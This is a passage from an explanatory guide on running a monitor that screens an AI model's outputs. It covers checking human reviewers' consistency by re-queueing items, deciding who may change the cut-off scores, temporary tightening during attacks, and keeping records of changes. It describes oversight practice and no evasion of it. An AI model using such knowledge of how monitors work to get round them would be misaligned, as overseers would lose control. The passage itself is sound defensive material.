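The reviewers' yield can mislead if it counts unconfirmed verdicts. In the running example, reviewers block 227 items a day, of which only 24 are harmful. If they cleared 93% of benign items instead of 95%, the number of blocked items would rise to about 310 with no change in the traffic. To detect such a shift, the operator can return some previously judged items to the queue without telling the reviewers. If errors on benign items were random, two verdicts on the same benign item would agree about 90% of the time. Lower agreement suggests that reviewers are tired or that the policy is unclear. High agreement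 doesn't prove accuracy, since a reviewer who approves every item would also give the same verdict each time.

### Who may move a cut-off

Changing the weights given to different outcomes, for example by deciding that a miss is as bad as 200 false blocks instead of 100, is a policy decision that belongs to someone accountable for both the harm and the blocked users. If the weights stay the same, the team that runs the monitor can update the cut-off scores within agreed limits after a new calibration or a new estimate of prevalence.

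Neither reviewers nor sales staff should be able to move a cut-off alone, since a narrower escalate zone means less work for reviewers and fewer customer complaints for sales staff. During an attack, staff on duty may need to tighten the cut-offs at once. These changes should expire after a few days unless someone with the authority to do so confirms them.

Frequent small adjustments to the cut-offs are rarely worthwhile. If prevalence doubled in the running example and the operator kept the old cut-offs, the daily cost would be only about 7% higher than with the best cut-offs for the new prevalence. A team that adjusts for every daily fluctuation will mostly be reacting to noise, and the changing cut-offs will make the tracked figures harder to interpret. A sensible rule is to act when the evidence suggests that prevalence has changed by a factor of two or more, or when the harmful share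 of blocked items drops sharply.

For each change, the record should give the old and new cut-offs, the costs, the estimates of prevalence and reviewer accuracy with their intervals, the versions of the monitor and the monitored model, and the name of the person who approved the change. It should also give the expected number of reviews and misses, so that others can compare the forecast with what happened. If the operator keeps the raw scores as well as the decisions, anyone investigating a serious miss can work out whether the previous cut-offs would have caught it and how many more legitimate items they would have blocked.
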